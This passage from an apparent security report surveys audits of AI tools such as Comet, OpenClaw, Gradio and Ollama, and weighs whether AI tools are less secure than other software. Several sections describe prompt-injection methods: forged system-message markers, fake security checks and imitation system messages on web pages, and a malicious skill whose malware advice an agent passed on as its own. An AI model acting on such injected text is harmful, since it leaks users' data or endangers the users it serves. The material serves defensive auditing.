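In one case, an application joined several messages into a single string before passing it to the model. Markers in the string showed where each message began and ended, and whether it was an ordinary message or a system message. System messages carry the developer's instructions and have more authority. The application didn't remove these markers from users' text, so an attacker could write markers that ended their own message and opened a system message, then add any instruction. In the auditors' example,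 the instruction was to convince the victim to send the attacker money.

This is much like Leafbox's semicolon, and a developer can fix it similarly, by stripping the markers from users' text or altering them so that they no longer work. An auditor can easily test the fix without running the model, by submitting text that contains markers and inspecting the resulting string, which is the same every time. However, the attacker's words still reach the model, now correctly labelled as a user's, and the model may follow them.

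The other finding concerned an application that lets people upload documents and images and ask a model about them. An analyst might upload a set of PDFs, some from people she doesn't know. Korczynski and Korczynski showed that one hostile file could make the model give harmful health recommendations, or omit or contradict the other documents. They couldn't trace the problem to any line of code. They found it by considering the application's purpose, which was to answer questions about unvetted files. They called the result an "attacker-controlled hallucination", although the model is repeating what was in its input rather than inventing it.

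Escaping doesn't help here, because a false medical claim contains no forbidden characters. A filter would have to distinguish false claims from true ones. Korczynski and Korczynski wrote that no available mechanism prevents such attacks. The developer could show which document each statement comes from, or warn users when documents disagree, and an auditor could measure how much either step helps. But no repair would let the auditor mark the finding as resolved. It belongs in the report as a continuing risk, with a success rate and a description of the documents that produced it.

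### Perplexity's Comet browser

Comet is a web browser with a built-in assistant that can read pages, search the user's browsing history and operate the browser. It isn't open source, but its audit is a useful example of auditing methods. Perplexity commissioned the audit before the browser's launch, and Trail of Bits carried it out in April 2025. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes the work.

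The auditors began with two trust zones. The user's machine held cookies, browser profiles and browsing data, while Perplexity's servers ran the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools connected the zones, so the auditors treated each tool as a possible path for private data. They then chose one harm, in which a user asks the assistant to summarise a page that an attacker controls and the user's Gmail messages end up on the attacker's server.

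They did this with five exploits built from four techniques. Some pages contained a fake security check for the assistant to complete. Others presented their instructions as steps needed for the summary, or imitated messages from the system or the user. The auditors had made up the labels on these imitation messages, but the assistant often acted on the messages anyway. Removing genuine markers from a page, as in the Ada Logics repair, would not have stopped these attacks.

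One result shows how unpredictable such tests are. The auditors had accidentally misspelled several words in a fake warning, and when they corrected the spelling, the assistant identified the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. Trail of Bits concluded that the exploit needed the typos, but the post doesn't give the number of attempts. If both versions worked half the time, a single trial of each would produce this result one time in four.

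Trail of Bits made five recommendations: model threats from the start, separate system instructions from outside content, test systematically with a library of attacks, give the agent as few permissions as possible, and treat its input like any other untrusted input. Limiting permissions seems the most dependable, because it works even when the model follows the attacker's text. For example, an assistant without access to Gmail can't forward messages from it.

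Perplexity's security lead said that the audit had helped the company close these gaps before launch, but not all of them stayed closed. According to PPC Land, Brave disclosed on 20 August 2025 that hidden text on web pages could still get Comet to reveal account credentials and one-time passwords. Tom's Hardware quotes Brave's explanation that Comet passed part of a page to the model "without distinguishing between the user's instructions and untrusted content". Chaikin and Sahib acknowledge in *Agentic Browser Security* that Brave makes a competing browser and was building a similar assistant. Even so, Brave's researchers demonstrated the attack with a Reddit post that could take over a user's Perplexity account. The separation that Trail of Bits had recommended was evidently still incomplete four months after the audit.

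### The rise of OpenClaw

OpenClaw gives an agent far more access than a browser does. It takes instructions through chat services such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and it can execute commands, read files and email, and work in the background all day. Peter Steinberger, a developer in Vienna, released it in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. *ИИ-агент или угроза?* (2026), a chronology in the Russian magazine Xakep, reports that he admitted building it in a few weeks with AI-written code, without much testing or regard for security.

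OpenClaw spread very quickly. On 29 January 2026, the day it took its present name, Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* reported that it had gained over 85,000 GitHub stars in about a week. It had 200,000 by mid-February, according to Fort's *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*. Fort, whose company uses AI to look for software flaws, added that millions of people were running OpenClaw and very few were auditing it. Stars are only bookmarks, so they can't confirm the number of users. On 14 February, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI, and the project began moving to a foundation with OpenAI's support (SecurityWeek, *OpenClaw Security Issues Continue as SecureClaw Open Source Tool Debuts*).

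The first warnings about OpenClaw concerned installations exposed to the internet. Jamieson O'Reilly, who runs the security firm Dvuln, manually checked a few dozen and found eight with no protection at all. He probably did this in January, since he still called the program Clawdbot. OpenClaw automatically accepted connections from its own machine. Many owners had put it behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives outside requests and passes them on locally, and if they configured the proxy wrongly, OpenClaw treated every outside request as local. An intruder could read conversations, take passwords for other services and run commands. On one server, O'Reilly found the codes for linking a new phone to the owner's Signal account.

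Published counts of open installations vary widely. In May, Xakep wrote of thousands in its introduction and hundreds of thousands in a heading. O'Reilly's sample is small, but he examined each installation and found that some reachable ones were protected. He later took charge of security and trust at OpenClaw.

Two early flaws in OpenClaw resembled those found in the Gradio audit. University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes one that researchers found in late January: a malicious link could make OpenClaw's control page send its access token to an attacker's server. The other flaw let a malicious website make unlimited guesses at the password of the OpenClaw program running on a visitor's computer, and then take full control. The developers fixed the second flaw within 24 hours, according to TechRadar's *OpenClaw has yet another major security flaw*.

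### OpenClaw's published trust model

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* sets out what the developers treat as a vulnerability. All messages and commands pass through a central server called the gateway, and each gateway serves one person or a team whose members trust each other. Anyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's powers, so people who don't trust each other need separate gateways.

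The document advises the owner to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and to rely on the model last, on the assumption that someone will manipulate it. This order of defences is sensible for the same reason that limited permissions were the best of the Comet recommendations.

The developers' rule on bug reports is more debatable. They take no action on a report of prompt injection unless the attack also bypasses a policy, a login or a sandbox, which is a compartment that limits what a program can reach. They already assume that text can manipulate the model, so they learn little from another demonstration. But the rule also excludes the earlier example of the forwarded invoices. The owner has lost the invoices, but if the agent had permission to read and send email, the attack bypassed no policy or login and so isn't a vulnerability under the trust model.

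The rule does help maintainers handle large numbers of reports. OpenClaw's maintainers counted 1,309 advisories, or formal vulnerability reports, between 10 January and 30 April 2026. They published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. They rejected 95 of the 109 reports marked critical. The invalid reports were typically about the agent running commands or plugins containing code. The maintainers made these judgments themselves, and Steinberger has an obvious interest in a low count, but a report that an agent can run commands adds nothing new.

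OpenClaw's documents contradict each other on whether commands need the owner's approval by default. The trust model describes running commands without approval as intentional behaviour. According to a separate page on the project's security programme, OpenClaw denies unlisted commands and asks the owner first. Neither page is dated, and the default may have changed between them. An auditor would have to install a particular version to check its default.

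The defaults also matter in a dispute over *Agents of Chaos*, a paper from February in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and reported serious failures. OpenClaw objected that the researchers had switched off the guardrails, given the agents broad access and used no sandbox, and then presented the results as what ordinary users get. It is fair to demand that a test describe its settings, but an ordinary installation may be closer to the researchers' setup than OpenClaw suggests. The trust model now lists running commands without approval as the default. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarises an article in The Register, reports that version 2.0 shipped with its sandbox for untrusted code switched off.

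### What 470 advisories contain

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts OpenClaw's advisories by the part of the program they affect. The set grew from 190 advisories in February to 470 by mid-April.

| Part of OpenClaw | February | April |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 40 | 121 |
| Connections to chat services | 35 | 119 |
| Rules on which commands may run | 46 | 77 |
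| Tools for files, browsing and commands | 40 | 69 |
| Sandbox | 17 | 39 |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 |
| Text that reaches the model | 5 | 11 |
| User's operating system | 0 | 3 |
| Connection to the model's provider | 0 | 2 |
| Messages between agents | 0 | 1 |

Many of the chat flaws came from identifying users by names they could change. Suppose the owner tells OpenClaw to accept orders only from `alice`. The chat service Nextcloud Talk gives each user a permanent identifier and a display name that the user can change at will, and OpenClaw accepted either. Anyone could rename themselves `alice` and give the agent orders. The Telegram connection had a similar flaw, and one of its automated tests checked that logging in by username worked. When the developers fixed the flaw, they reversed the test's expected result, so it now checks that usernames don't work. Programmers had written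 each connection separately and decided each time whom to accept, and 13 advisories in the February set record the same error.

One of the three main conclusions Suwansathit and colleagues draw is that several moderate or high-severity flaws could combine into a complete takeover of the user's computer. If an attacker could influence the settings the model chose for a tool, the program would connect to the attacker's server and reveal its access token. The attacker could then use the token to log in to the gateway as its operator, and use another flaw to run any command. Rating each flaw separately understated the danger, so auditors should also rate the combination.

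Their second conclusion is that a command's text alone doesn't reliably show what the computer will do with it. OpenClaw's rules judged commands by their text. Three bugs came from the assumption that this was enough, but the developers fixed them as separate problems.

The third conclusion is about skills, which are folders of written instructions that extend what an agent can do. One skill, presented as a source of financial data, included instructions for users to first download and run a program that was malicious. OpenClaw gave the skill's text the same authority as the owner's instructions, so the agent passed on the advice as its own. In their abstract, Suwansathit and colleagues describe the attack as running "entirely within the LLM context", but in their detailed account the agent only gave the advice, and the user ran the program. None of OpenClaw's restrictions applied, because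 the user wasn't acting through OpenClaw.

### Access control and the language model

The table sorts advisories by location rather than cause, so it allows only a rough estimate of the number of access-control flaws. The gateway and the chat connections, which mainly control who may give instructions, account for 240 of the 470 advisories, or 51%. Some of these are other kinds of web flaw, but in the February set 23 of the 35 chat advisories were failures to establish who had sent a message. Another 185, or 39%, concern commands, tools and the sandbox, and many of these involve familiar errors such as unchecked file paths.

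Flaws specific to language models are rare by comparison. The last three rows that involve the model or its messages (text reaching the model, the provider's connection and messages between agents) total 14 advisories, or 3%. Including every plugin and skill flaw raises the share to 9%, but that figure is too high because the group also contains ordinary errors.

Jesse (2026), a security engineer at Atlassian who works full-time as an OpenClaw maintainer, takes a similar view in *How I Accidentally Ended Up Helping Secure OpenClaw*. He describes the security of language models as many old problems compressed into one fast-moving product. He also writes that AI generated almost all of OpenClaw's code and that maintainers can add changes without restriction. This may help explain why the same mistakes appear so often.

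The 3% figure is a poor measure of the risk, though. OpenClaw rejects reports that show only prompt injection, so the most common form of the problem rarely becomes a published advisory. A count also gives equal weight to a flaw that an update fixes and a weakness that remains in every version. An attacker may need both kinds. In the takeover that Suwansathit and colleagues describe, the attacker would first influence the model, then exploit faulty access control to complete the attack.

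Code can partly fix some of the flaws specific to models. In OpenClaw, for example, when one agent sent a message to another, the software stored it as if the user had typed it. The developers added a record of where each message came from and a note to the receiving model that the message came from another session. The record is reliable because ordinary code creates it, but only repeated tests can establish whether the model gives the message less weight as a result.

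### The audit of September 2026

Trail of Bits' library lists an OpenClaw audit for OpenAI, dated September 2026. The audit was part of a wider programme, and OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says the programme's security engineers check findings before passing them to maintainers. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) summarises the project's own account of the results, which lists 24 confirmed vulnerabilities (two high severity, 16 medium and six low). The developers fixed all the "actionable" ones in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33. These figures deserve some caution because they come from the audited project, whose founder works for OpenAI.

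Most of the recurring causes again involved permissions. When an agent split a request into several steps, the limits on the person who made the request didn't always carry over to the later steps. OpenClaw sometimes had several internal names for the same thing, which led to inconsistencies, and sometimes checked one resource and then acted on another. Long-running agents were also a problem because the owner might withdraw someone's access while an agent was working on that person's request. A check at the start can't detect that change, so the program has to check again before each action.

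An auditor can test all of these without having to manipulate a model, and a developer can fix them permanently. Under OpenClaw's trust model, a hostile email that steers an agent within its permissions would not have counted toward the 24, however often the attack worked.

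## Are AI tools less secure than conventional software?

Most of the flaws auditors found in OpenClaw were ordinary permission mistakes, and nearly all of those in Gradio were ordinary web flaws. These findings don't show whether AI tools are less secure than other software, because auditors find flaws in almost every program they examine. People also use "less secure" to mean at least five things, and each requires different evidence.

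| Meaning of "less secure" | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| More defects per line of code | Equally thorough searches of similar AI and conventional programs |
| Worse development practice | Project records of who reviews changes and which checks run |
| More dangerous defaults | The settings a new user gets, and scans of what is open to the internet |
| Slower repair | The dates when people report, fix and install updates for a flaw |
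| Greater harm when attacked | Severity ratings, and the data and powers an intruder gains |

A program can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, the botanist could carefully review every change to Leafbox and still release it without a password.

### The review of 25 AI projects

The fullest evidence on development practice comes from Korczynski and Korczynski's review. They chose 25 projects for their popularity, activity on GitHub and relevance to AI development. The projects range from chatgpt-web, with 1,900 GitHub stars, to the agent AutoGPT, with 172,000, and include training tools, app builders and programs for running models at home. Eight belong to Hugging Face, so one company's habits have a large effect on the totals. The auditors did not contact the maintainers beforehand.

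| Practice | Result among the 25 projects |
|---|---|
| Activity | 21 active, 2 partly active, 2 inactive |
| Static analysis for security | 19 ran none, 5 had some, 1 ran it on every change |
| Fuzzing | 2 had fuzz tests, but neither ran them continuously |
| Dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 20 had some, including 5 with 100 or more |
| Automatic updates of dependencies | 11 had them |
| Security policy | 16 had none |
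| Review of changes | None reviewed every change consistently |
| Checks on downloaded data | None verified signatures, checksums or origin |
| CVEs in the previous two years | 13 had at least one |

Some of these results are less alarming than they look. In a few projects, most of the vulnerable dependencies were in example code that users were unlikely to deploy. The standard for reviewing changes was also strict, requiring approval from two maintainers who had not written any of the change. A project with one or two maintainers cannot meet it. Still, many projects merged changes that nobody had reviewed.

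The result on downloaded data is more worrying. Two of the vulnerabilities came from applications that fetched data from a remote source, for training or for the model to read, without checking that it was the data they expected. Anyone who took over the source could replace the data. In one of their few comparisons of AI tools with conventional software, Korczynski and Korczynski point out that package managers routinely use checksums and signatures against this attack. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

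They spent four hours reading each project's code, 100 hours in total, with a particular focus on OWASP's 2024 list of risks for language models. They found ten vulnerabilities specific to AI, an average of one every ten hours. Only one of the earlier CVEs in the 13 projects belonged to a class on that list, and it was a conventional flaw that could also lead to prompt injection. The difference probably reflects what people were looking for, since the earlier researchers had no reason to start from OWASP's list.

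The auditors also wrote fuzz tests for one project in a memory-unsafe language and connected the project to OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source programs. The tests took little work and have since found nearly 50 bugs, at least ten of them relevant to security. But the project had not been fuzzed before, and a first round of fuzzing would probably find bugs in most C or C++ programs of its size, so the result doesn't show that its programmers were unusually careless.

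### No comparison group, and a missing audit

Korczynski and Korczynski's review shows that many popular AI projects lacked basic precautions in early 2025. They conclude that the rapid pace of AI development "came at the expense of secure engineering practices", but they had no group of slower-growing projects with better practices for comparison, and no figures for the same projects before they became popular. The review therefore doesn't show that speed was the reason, or that other projects took more precautions.

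Their reasoning about CVEs has a different problem. They found no signs of earlier security work in the 12 projects without recent CVEs, and inferred that a lack of research correlates with a lack of disclosures. This is plausible, because flaws go unreported when nobody examines the code. However, safetensors is one of the 25 projects, and Trail of Bits had audited it in March 2023.

The two facts are consistent only if safetensors was among the 13 projects with CVEs. That seems unlikely, because the security company Snyk lists no known security issues for the library. The reviewers most likely missed the audit, even though EleutherAI had announced it publicly and Hugging Face mentions it in a post that also describes the company's bug bounty.

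One missed audit undermines the correlation, though it doesn't change the other statistics. Nearly all the flaws found in safetensors were fixed, and the library apparently has no CVEs. A project without CVEs may therefore have gone unexamined, or its auditors and maintainers may have fixed the flaws without requesting identifiers. A company choosing between two AI tools can't distinguish these cases by counting CVEs.

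### The argument in four premises

This review is part of the case that AI tools are less secure, but people usually base the argument on how the tools were developed and what they do.

Some research code has become product code, and YOLOv7 is a clear example. Research software tends to have somewhat weaker security practices than established projects. *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026) assessed 5,937 research repositories with OpenSSF Scorecard, an automated tool that grades practices such as code review from 0 to 10. Their median score was 2.9, compared with 3.9 for projects of the Apache Software Foundation, a long-established open-source organization.

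Some AI tools began as research code, but many did not, so that origin can't support a claim about all of them. Ollama and Flowise, both in the review of 25, began as tools for users, not as supplements to papers. The Scorecard gap between research repositories and Apache projects is also modest, and the research repositories cover far more than AI. *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (2025) found 3,248 research repositories scoring well below the recommended threshold of 7, but Apache's median is well below it too.

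**The number of projects grew faster than their maintenance.** Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, collected 688 repositories of reusable AI software. Of these, 124 dated from 2023, 142 from 2024, 262 from 2025 and 148 from the first three months of 2026. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classed over half of 8,401 Model Context Protocol projects as low-value or abandoned.

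But abandoned projects are common in open source. According to *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026), an earlier analysis of PyPI, the public index of Python packages, found that 75.9% scored zero for maintenance. The well-known AI projects look more active. Programmers had updated 428 of Dong and colleagues' 688 repositories in March 2026 alone, and 21 of the 25 in the Ada Logics review were active, although the reviewers had partly selected for activity.

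The premise is stronger if it refers to how carefully code is checked rather than how actively it is maintained. A project can merge changes every day without anyone reading them carefully, and the review of 25 projects suggests that several did.

**AI tools accept untrusted files and text by design.** People download models from strangers, and agents read strangers' email. This makes the tools targets, but how secure they are depends on how well they contain what they accept. Web browsers, for example, run code from every site their users visit, and people don't consider them badly made for that reason.

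AI tools have started to add such containment, but it often fails. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, was in the review of 25 and has roughly seven million downloads a month. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* covers three high-severity flaws that Zafran Security published in July 2026. Each let a crafted model run code despite the `trust_remote_code` safeguard. These mistakes were repairable, so the premise supports the claim that AI tools have immature defences, but not that they are permanently weak.

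**Some flaws have no known complete fix.** Prompt injection is the main example. Phishing has no complete fix either, but companies still use email and limit what a deceived employee can do. Many attacks on language models also rely on an ordinary programming error that a developer can repair. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in Langroid, a framework for building agents. An attacker's text causes the model to write a malicious expression, which the program then evaluates. The developer can't guarantee that the model will never write such an expression, but can stop the program from evaluating it.

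This remedy doesn't help when the user needs the tool to take the dangerous action. An email assistant, for example, has to be able to send email. The premise therefore holds for agents and for assistants that read unvetted documents, but it doesn't apply to safetensors or to the part of an inference server that divides requests into chunks.

Someone could accept all four premises and still believe that AI tools have no more defects per line of code than a typical website, because none of the premises concerns how many mistakes programmers make.

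### Defects per line of code

The recent studies of AI vulnerabilities classify public records. They don't count flaws per line of code or search AI and conventional programs with equal effort. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) sorts GitHub advisories that mention language models. *Security in the Wild* (Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu, 2025) compares applications built on language models with the frameworks that run the models. Their results and those of the two studies introduced above follow.

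| Study | Sample | Main result on the kinds of flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 2,888 vulnerabilities matched to 230 AI components | Only 41 required a language model's involvement |
| Dong and colleagues | 251 vulnerabilities disclosed since January 2024 | The same kinds of flaw recurred across projects |
| Shifat and colleagues | 295 advisories, January 2025 to January 2026 | Injection and unsafe deserialization dominated |
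| Gomez-Rangel and colleagues | 50 advisories, up to June 2025 | Web flaws in applications, memory and deserialization flaws in frameworks |

Familiar programming mistakes dominate in all the studies, but the results seem to differ on how many flaws involve the model. Ma and colleagues' 41 cases are 1.4% of their records, whereas Shifat and colleagues assigned 18% of a sample of 100 advisories to prompt injection. Much of the difference comes from definitions. Ma and colleagues counted a flaw only if the attack could not work without the model, and their starting list covered machine learning in general. Shifat and colleagues started from advisories about language models and labelled each with the kinds of risk it involved, giving 37 of the 100 more than one label.

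AI tools have some different types of flaws from conventional software, but this doesn't show that AI code has more flaws. *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries* (2022) found that numerical and memory errors were common in the libraries it covered but not in general software. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues found that 15 of the 29 framework advisories had no standard category. Some of these concerned features found only in language-model servers. One such feature reuses earlier calculations when two prompts begin with the same words, which can leak information through response times.

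Raw vulnerability counts are a poor guide to how secure AI tools are, partly because vulnerabilities cluster in particular projects. All 251 vulnerabilities in Dong and colleagues' study came from 18 projects. They found more than 17 variants of one mistake across different database modules in LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data. The mistake lets outside text become part of a database command. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) attributes 21 CVEs to two frameworks that look up documents for a model, compared with 41 for 12 agent frameworks. One repeated mistake or one persistent researcher can greatly change a project's total.

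Public attention also inflates counts of reported vulnerabilities. Bounties on huntr add to the reports about AI software, and better-known projects attract the most reports. vLLM accounted for 18 of the 50 advisories in Gomez-Rangel and colleagues' study. That may be because vLLM is unusually weak, or because its maintainers publish what they fix and many people read its code.

Thorough searches also uncover more flaws in conventional software. OpenUK reports Anthropic's estimate that its tools found 6,202 high or critical issues in more than 1,000 open-source projects, but cautions that such vendor figures are largely self-reported and hard to compare.

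Published audits could provide a better comparison. The YOLOv7, safetensors, Gradio and ExecuTorch audits produced between three and seven findings per engineer-week. OSTIF published 24 audits in 2025, which averaged about ten findings with a security impact each (231 in total). ExecuTorch's 42 findings are far above that average, but its audit may have been larger than most, and OSTIF's summary doesn't give the total engineer-weeks. A consultancy that audits both AI tools and conventional software could calculate findings per engineer-week and per thousand lines from its own records. That comparison would still need care, because clients don't choose projects at random and some languages prevent whole classes of error.

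It is also hard to say which software counts as an AI tool. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) observes that Python, pandas and SciPy, which are general-purpose tools, underlie everything from language-model research to model evaluation. The BadHost vulnerability exposed vLLM, but the mistake was in Starlette, a general-purpose web framework. Counting it against AI tools would reflect the risk to their users, but it would also blame their programmers for a mistake in someone else's code.

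The evidence therefore doesn't show whether AI tools have more defects per line than conventional software, fewer, or the same number.

### Development practice

Development practices can be compared more directly. Nine of the 25 projects (36%) had a security policy. *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (2026) reports that 69.3% of repositories linked to advisories that originated in GitHub's own repository system had a policy, as did 39.5% of the other repositories linked to published advisories.

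The AI projects' result, 36%, is close to the lower figure. But even if the 25 projects were a random sample, which they weren't, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 55%. Projects with published advisories are also more likely than average to have thought about security, so an ordinary open-source project may well do worse than either group.

It is also unclear whether AI tools have fewer automated security checks than conventional software. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues saw none in the build process of any project they examined, which fits the finding that 19 of the 25 ran no static analysis for security. But neither team applied the same test to conventional projects.

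Popular AI projects probably have worse security practices than the best-run conventional software, and roughly the same practices as open source in general. That is still concerning, because a widely used program should meet a higher standard than a typical package on PyPI, and Ollama had 129,000 GitHub stars when Korczynski and Korczynski reviewed it.

### Defaults

The evidence that AI tools are less secure is stronger for their default settings. Ollama has no login. The ordinary version is closed to the network by default, but the official Docker setup accepts requests from anywhere, and online tutorials routinely tell users to open the ordinary version too. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched the internet for open installations every day for a year, starting in February 2025. They found 152,137 addresses in total and about 13,000 on an average day, and the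 daily number was 53% higher at the end than at the start.

A quarter of the exposed addresses appeared on only one day, and some may have belonged to people running a short experiment rather than to careless companies. Conventional software has the same problem, and Xu and colleagues cite earlier research on exposed databases and cloud storage. They didn't scan for a conventional program in the same way, so their figures can't show that AI tools are worse.

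The pattern across tools is more persuasive than any scan. Ollama, Ray, Triton and OpenClaw have all shipped with a login or sandbox missing or switched off. Their makers had different reasons, and most of the choices were reasonable for one person on a private machine, but they are bad defaults for software that people regularly put on the internet. Most modern web services would at least require a new owner to set a password before strangers could run commands or use expensive processors. It seems, then, that model servers and agents often have more dangerous defaults than comparable conventional services. This doesn't apply to libraries such as safetensors, which don't listen on a network.

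### Repair

Gomez-Rangel and colleagues give the most damaging figures on repair times, though the comparison with traditional open-source projects is much weaker than it looks. Applications built on language models took an average of 234 days to fix a vulnerability and frameworks took 504, compared with about 40 days for traditional projects.

The AI figures run from the release of the vulnerable version to the release of the fix, so they include the time before anyone knew about the flaw. The 40-day average comes from a separate study of how long patches took to reach different branches of a project, and may not start from the same point. For 14 of the 29 patched framework flaws, the advisory didn't say when the flaw first appeared, so Gomez-Rangel and colleagues assumed it had been there since the project's first release, which lengthens the measured delay.

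The delays also varied widely around these averages. Half of the application flaws lasted no more than 41 days. The longest delay among the frameworks was 2,340 days, which must have come from Amazon's SageMaker toolkit, because llama.cpp and vLLM only appeared in 2023.

The same article gives averages of about two years for Chromium, the open-source basis of the Chrome browser, and about seven years for OpenSSL. The AI frameworks are quicker by this measure, but the comparison favours them because they are newer. A program released in 2023 could not have a seven-year-old flaw by 2025, however little its maintainers worked.

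A better measure would start when the maintainers receive a report. *SoK* (2026), a survey of what language models can do in vulnerability research, gives a median of 44 days for Chrome to fix external reports in 2025. No matching figure exists for a broad set of AI projects. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) found that developers had fixed 68.9% of vulnerabilities in these repositories' dependencies before disclosure. For those fixed later, the median delay was 25 days. This delay is measured from disclosure, not from the initial report, so it isn't evidence that the developers were faster than Chrome.

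Whether a vulnerability gets fixed may depend more on how it is reported than on whether the project involves AI. According to *SoK*, most vulnerabilities reported to open-source projects in bulk remain unfixed. The difference between the repairs to ExecuTorch and llama.cpp is consistent with this.

Flaws that depend on the model seem harder to repair. Ma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of repair agent and language model on fixing their 41 cases and a set of conventional vulnerabilities. The success rate on the first attempt was on average 10.8% lower for the model-dependent flaws. Many patches either blocked the attack but broke the program or left it working but still vulnerable. The study tested automated repair, so human maintainers may not have the same difficulty. But maintainers have no complete fix for prompt injection itself.

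A fix also has to reach users. For five vulnerabilities in Ollama, Xu and colleagues saw between 0.43% and 2.90% of the affected addresses upgrade. This probably undercounts the owners who upgraded, because half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer, and an owner who upgraded and returned at a new address would not count. The average version improved mainly because old addresses disappeared and new ones arrived. Owners of exposed Ollama servers evidently rarely update them in place, but there is no good evidence that maintainers of AI tools are slower than other maintainers.

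### Harm when attacked

Ma and colleagues found that 21 of the 41 flaws that depend on a language model (51.2%) were critical. They describe this share as much higher than for conventional software, but their abstract gives 30.3% more critical cases and their main text gives 35.1%. The sample is small, and bounty hunters have a reason to look for severe flaws. Even so, the gap is probably too large to be an accident of counting. When a model's output reaches a function that runs code, an attacker can usually do whatever the program can do.

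Ordinary flaws in AI tools have less extreme severity ratings. Of the advisories Shifat and colleagues studied, about a fifth were rated critical. Severity scores are also a poor guide to the risk in a particular installation.

An intruder's gains are easier to compare. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues describe missing permission checks that would expose a configuration file in an ordinary web application. In an application built on a language model, the same file may contain keys that let the intruder run queries at the owner's expense or read users' prompts. An intruder can gain even more from an agent, because a flaw in how it controls who may give it orders can open the owner's email, files and command line at once.

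Conventional software can be just as dangerous as AI tools. A serious flaw in OpenSSL affects far more people than one in a typical agent, and a password manager holds secrets at least as valuable as those on a model server. The harm a flaw can do depends on what the software can access and how many people use it. In agents and shared model servers, the same programming mistake will often do more damage than in an ordinary web application. For a program like Hugging Face's Evaluate, which calculates how well a model performs, there is little reason to expect any difference.

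## Has deployment outpaced security review?

Several of the tools described above were in wide use before anyone audited them, and many security specialists think this is typical. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), companies often take up new AI features before their security is ready for them. The claim is hard to test in that form, because it doesn't specify what counts as a review or how late is too late. Three measurements would help:

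- the delay between a tool's wide use and its first published audit
- the share of organisations that check an AI tool's security before using it
- how soon attackers exploit a newly disclosed flaw, compared with how soon owners install the fix

An early audit doesn't make up for slow updates. If an outside firm audited Leafbox before its launch but the botanist took a month to install each update, attackers could still break in through a flaw that became public the week before.

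### From first release to first audit

Delays in the table are measured from each tool's first public release, because nobody records when a tool comes into wide use. This overstates the delays, since most tools have few users at first. The count ends when the auditors did their work, although users sometimes waited months more for the report.

| Tool | First release | Sign of wide use | First known outside audit | Delay |
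|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv7 | July 2022 | 1,566 open issues by mid-2025 | June 2023, 4 engineer-weeks | 11 months |
| safetensors | Autumn 2022 | A supporter called it a de facto standard in April 2026 | March 2023, 2 engineer-weeks | About 6 months |
| Gradio | 2019 | Over 6 million installations a month in 2024 | July 2024, 4 engineer-weeks | About 5 years |
| ExecuTorch | October 2023 | Hard to count, because it runs inside other apps | January 2026, 9 engineer-weeks | Over 2 years |
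| vLLM | June 2023 | OSTIF names it among the projects behind most Python language-model systems in 2026 | January 2026, size not stated | About 2½ years |
| llama.cpp | March 2023 | Ollama, which uses it, had 129,000 GitHub stars by early 2025 | None known | Over 3½ years so far |
| OpenClaw | November 2025 | 200,000 GitHub stars by mid-February 2026 | September 2026 | About 10 months |

OpenClaw, the only one of the seven whose rise has a precise date, took off in late January 2026, so it was popular and unaudited for at least seven months. By contrast, the sponsors of safetensors ordered an audit before they made the format a default, and the main deployment came after the review. Hugging Face also had Gradio 5 audited before its release, but by then researchers had been putting earlier versions on the internet for years.

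The vLLM audit illustrates the risk of delaying a review. X41 D-Sec found a login bypass that had been in the program since version 0.3.0, from early 2024. For about two years, strangers could have used models whose operators had set a key to keep them out. An audit in 2024 might have caught the flaw, though it could also have missed it.

Code that has never been audited may still have been examined. Outsiders had reported hundreds of flaws in OpenClaw months before Trail of Bits audited it, and Cyera had examined parts of llama.cpp. But outsiders choose what to examine and may all choose the same parts, whereas an auditor agrees to cover a defined part of the program.

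The table doesn't include private audits. A bank that builds a product on llama.cpp could pay a consultancy to examine it without publishing the report, and the table would still show "none known". The choice of tools also makes audits look more common than they are. Most of the seven are in the table because somebody audited them, so they can't show what share of AI tools get an audit.

That share is probably small, because there are few auditors and many projects. OSTIF published 24 audits in 2025 and worked on behalf of almost 50 projects, across all kinds of software. It had five audits or similar engagements under way in the middle of this year (OSTIF, 2026). At its 2025 pace, OSTIF would need nearly 29 years to audit each of the 688 AI repositories in Dong and colleagues' study once, even if it audited nothing else. Most of the 688 don't need a full audit, but auditing just the most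 important tenth would still take almost three years.

### What organisations say they check

In the best available survey, the World Economic Forum asked respondents whether their organisation had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them. The share who said yes rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. In 2026, 40% of organisations reviewed their tools periodically, 24% assessed them once, and about a third had no process.

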